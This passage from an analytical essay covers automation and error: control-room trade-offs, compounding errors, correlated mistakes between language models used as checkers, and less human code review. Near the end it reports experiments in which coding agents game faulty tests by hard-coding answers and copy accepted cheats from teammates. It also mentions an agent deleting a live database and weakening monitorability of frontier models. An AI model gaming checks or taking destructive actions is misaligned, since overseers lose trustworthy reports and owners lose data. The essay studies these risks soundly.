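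Situation awareness, or how well people understand what is happening in the system, bears more directly on whether they would notice an error. It tended to fall as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29. However, only five of the 11 experiments that measured it found a fall, and two found a rise.

The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments comparing machines that only supplied or analysed information with machines that also chose or carried out an action. The average correlation in these experiments was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. A likely reason is that people who choose an action themselves have to think the situation through, so they are better prepared to take over.

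That result is weaker than it looks. The figure of −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. The analysts also looked for such a boundary after seeing the overall results. Because they used ranks, a slight drop in performance counted as much as a disastrous one. Most participants were students. A machine that stops working is also easier to notice than one that keeps working and gives a wrong answer, so the experiments are better evidence of how people recover from a failure than of whether they notice one.

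### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Licensed crews followed realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, with software that automated the procedures to different degrees. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction. Their performance after a failure did not get worse, and their workload did not fall.

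Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most serious is that the support software never failed during the test, only a valve that did not close. Software that helps crews manage a plant might well help them manage a faulty valve. A proper test would have made the software recommend a wrong step or hide a critical fact. They also objected that the measure of awareness covered whether crews knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

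The other objections concern the strength of the evidence. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. The crews themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. And eight crews in each condition may have been too few. If more automation truly made three crews in four perform worse, a simple count of eight crews would reach the usual standard of significance only if all eight did worse, which would happen about one time in ten. (A comparison of actual response times would be more sensitive.)

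Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each objection in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. The two sides are partly answering different questions. The nuclear experiment offers little evidence about how crews cope with software that gives wrong instructions, for which the 2014 results are a better, though rough, guide. But the experiment gives some reason to think that trained crews are no worse off with more automated help when the software works and the plant fails.

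In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Perrow's theory of accidents that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. If so, nobody can use experiments in which students do simple tasks to predict how a control room will behave. But by the same reasoning, one control room may be a poor guide to another. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found benefits in a different complex control task. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. These results are encouraging, although performance can also be consistent because everyone makes the same mistake.

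### Errors in long tasks

Complex jobs tend to have more steps, which makes an error somewhere more likely even if no single step is difficult. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability rⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

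An agent with 99% reliability per step would complete a ten-step trial about nine times in ten but fail a 100-step job nearly two times in three. The same arithmetic applies to a machine that only reads gauges, if every reading in a long series has to be right. The length of the task is what matters here, and even a simple function can involve a very long task.

Error correction changes these numbers a great deal. Let e be the chance of an error in a step and c the chance that a check catches it, after which the agent tries the step again. Each attempt ends in one of three ways: the step is right, it is wrong and the check misses it, or it is wrong and the agent repeats it. The chance that a step ends up wrong is therefore

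e × (1 − c) / (1 − e × c).

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and a check catches 90% of those errors, the rate of uncaught errors is about 0.1% per step. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, about the same improvement as if the agent made a tenth as many errors.

Checking only the finished job also helps, but less. If a final check catches 90% of failed jobs and the agent starts again after each failure it catches, the job ends correctly about 85% of the time and takes 2.3 attempts on average. Both methods work only if someone can undo the faulty work. This is usually possible with software on a test computer, but nobody can undo the overheating of a furnace, so in that case the check has to come before the step.

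The table also assumes that errors are independent. If an agent always misreads the gauge at one plant in 100 and always reads the gauges at the other plants correctly, its average reliability is still 99%. But over 100 readings per plant, it makes no errors at 99 of the plants and 100 errors at the remaining one. Repeating the reading would not help at that plant, although its staff might notice such a persistent mistake sooner than a scattered one.

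Later stages can also make an early error bigger or smaller. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) advises engineers to trace each likely error through the whole system at the design stage. In one example, a light shows green above 50% and red below it, so it flickers if the reading hovers around 50%. A later stage that responds only to larger changes would remove the flicker, while an unstable stage could make it worse. In Uber's test car, a later stage made an early error worse because the path prediction started afresh each time the pedestrian's label changed.

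Larwood and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI system that recommends an order for landing aircraft. Small changes in the data change its recommendations so often that the air traffic controller cannot follow them. The controller may then start ignoring the system or accept its advice without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues offer no general formula for how much an error will grow, because that depends on the system.

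### A second system as a checker

Another way to catch errors is to have a second system check the work. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error only 1% of the time. If m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 100 and the second catches only 45 of those, so 55 get through. If the misses were independent, the second would catch 90 and only 10 would get through.

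Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. In one set, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but many pairs agreed far more often. Two of Meta's models, one apparently developed from the other, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Agreement was also higher between models that had the same developer, the same underlying design or a similar size.

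When two models tend to give the same wrong answer, a common safeguard becomes weaker, in which an operator asks both models and investigates only if their answers differ. Suppose both models are wrong at once in 5.5% of cases. If each chose at random from three wrong answers, they would differ in two-thirds of these cases, and the operator would miss the rest, or 1.8% of all cases. If they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, the operator would miss 5.3% of all cases.

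More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but become less useful for checking one another. The 2025 results come from older models, but Kelly and colleagues found shared mistakes in 2026, which suggests that the problem remains. Neither measurement covers models that review another system's work, which is a different task from answering the same question.

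### Twice as much code and fewer human reviews

Writing software is a complex function, and one company's experience seems at first to contradict the idea that errors in such functions are especially damaging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The average developer's code changes rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when AI was writing roughly 90% of them. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly.

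AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about half. They cannot tell how much of the rest of the increase came from AI.

Meanwhile, the share of code changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's number of changes had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half.

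A steady rate of reversals is weak evidence of steady quality when people are checking less closely, because someone has to notice a bad change before reversing it. Suppose that 4% of changes were bad before AI and that staff noticed and reversed half of them. If 8% are bad now and staff notice and reverse a quarter, they still reverse 2% of all changes, but the bad changes left in the product have risen from 2% to 6% of all changes. These figures are invented, and the study does not show that this happened. He and colleagues interpret their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and outages.

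The growth in bug fixes may be a warning sign. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the number of bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. Developers may have been fixing old bugs faster, or fixing new ones that AI had introduced. The data don't show which, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

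Human attention seems to have declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate for changes that used AI had dropped to 36% of its early 2024 level. The rate for changes without AI had dropped to 46%, so the decline was not limited to AI-assisted work.

At most, the software evidence counts against the trend by showing that a mistake in a complex output may do little harm if people can easily undo it, as a company usually can with a bad change to a website.

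### Cheating that spreads between agents

When several agents share their work, one agent's bad output can lead others to produce bad output too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote code for problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by making the program print the answer the test required. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead.

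When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and its instructions had not changed, so testing one agent alone would have missed nearly all of this behaviour.

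Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against other agents copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. A reviewer that good would probably catch most of the copies too, so copying is most dangerous when checks are weaker or cover only some of the work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Three rounds after cheating first appeared among the others, 30% of them were cheating. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem, compared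 with 32% of those that had not.

Warnings worked better than rejection. In one team experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and a second warning cut the number to two. The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

The experiments were narrow. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem that an agent could not pass honestly. A team of maintenance agents might seldom face such a task. If it did, the calculations above for long tasks and second checkers would be too optimistic, because both assume that errors occur independently. One simple precaution would be to keep rejected work out of the record that other agents read.

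Operators may also find it harder to catch such behaviour as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### The four functions side by side

For each function, the table below lists typical errors and one real case. Four cases are too few to establish how often each type of error causes harm, but they can show that the trend has exceptions.

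| Function | Typical error | Error cost | Who can notice, and when | Documented case | Does it fit the trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | False or missing reading | None until something acts on it | Anyone with a second source, usually before any action | 737 MAX: a false reading from one sensor | No: a simple error led to 346 deaths |
| Analysing it | Wrong label or prediction | Depends on the action that follows; grows if others reuse the label | Someone with independent evidence, before the action | Patriot, 2003: a jet labelled as a missile | Yes: the crew had a minute and little to check it against |
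| Choosing an action | Unsuitable plan or response | High if nobody has to approve it | An approver beforehand, or an onlooker once it begins | Cruise, 2023: a taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | Yes: remote staff saw the problem only after the car had moved off |
| Carrying it out | Wrong or badly performed action | The full harm at once, unless someone can undo it | Those affected, often only afterwards | Replit, 2025: an agent deleted a live database | No: the owner noticed and got the data back |

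The first row breaks the pattern because the automatic steps after the sensor could not expose its error. An error in gathering information normally has to get through three more functions before it hurts anyone. If each of them has an even chance of exposing it, only one such error in eight does harm. But a later function can expose the error only if it has its own information. On the 737 MAX, MCAS relied on the same single reading throughout. Similarly, in the case of the school at Minab, an old database entry got through several later reviews that seem to have relied on it.

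The last row breaks the pattern for a different reason, which is that the damage from the more complex system could be undone. Agents that carry out whole tasks perform the most complex function, but Replit still had an earlier version of the data. A worn brake on a factory press is a much simpler failure in the same function, but it can cause a permanent injury such as a crushed hand.

The complexity of an output also does not determine how hard it is to verify. Software that restores power to a town after a storm may have to compare millions of combinations of switches, but an engineer can simulate the chosen plan and see within seconds whether it would overload a line. Whether a man belongs to an armed group is a yes-or-no question, yet an officer looking at Lavender's score may have no way to check it.
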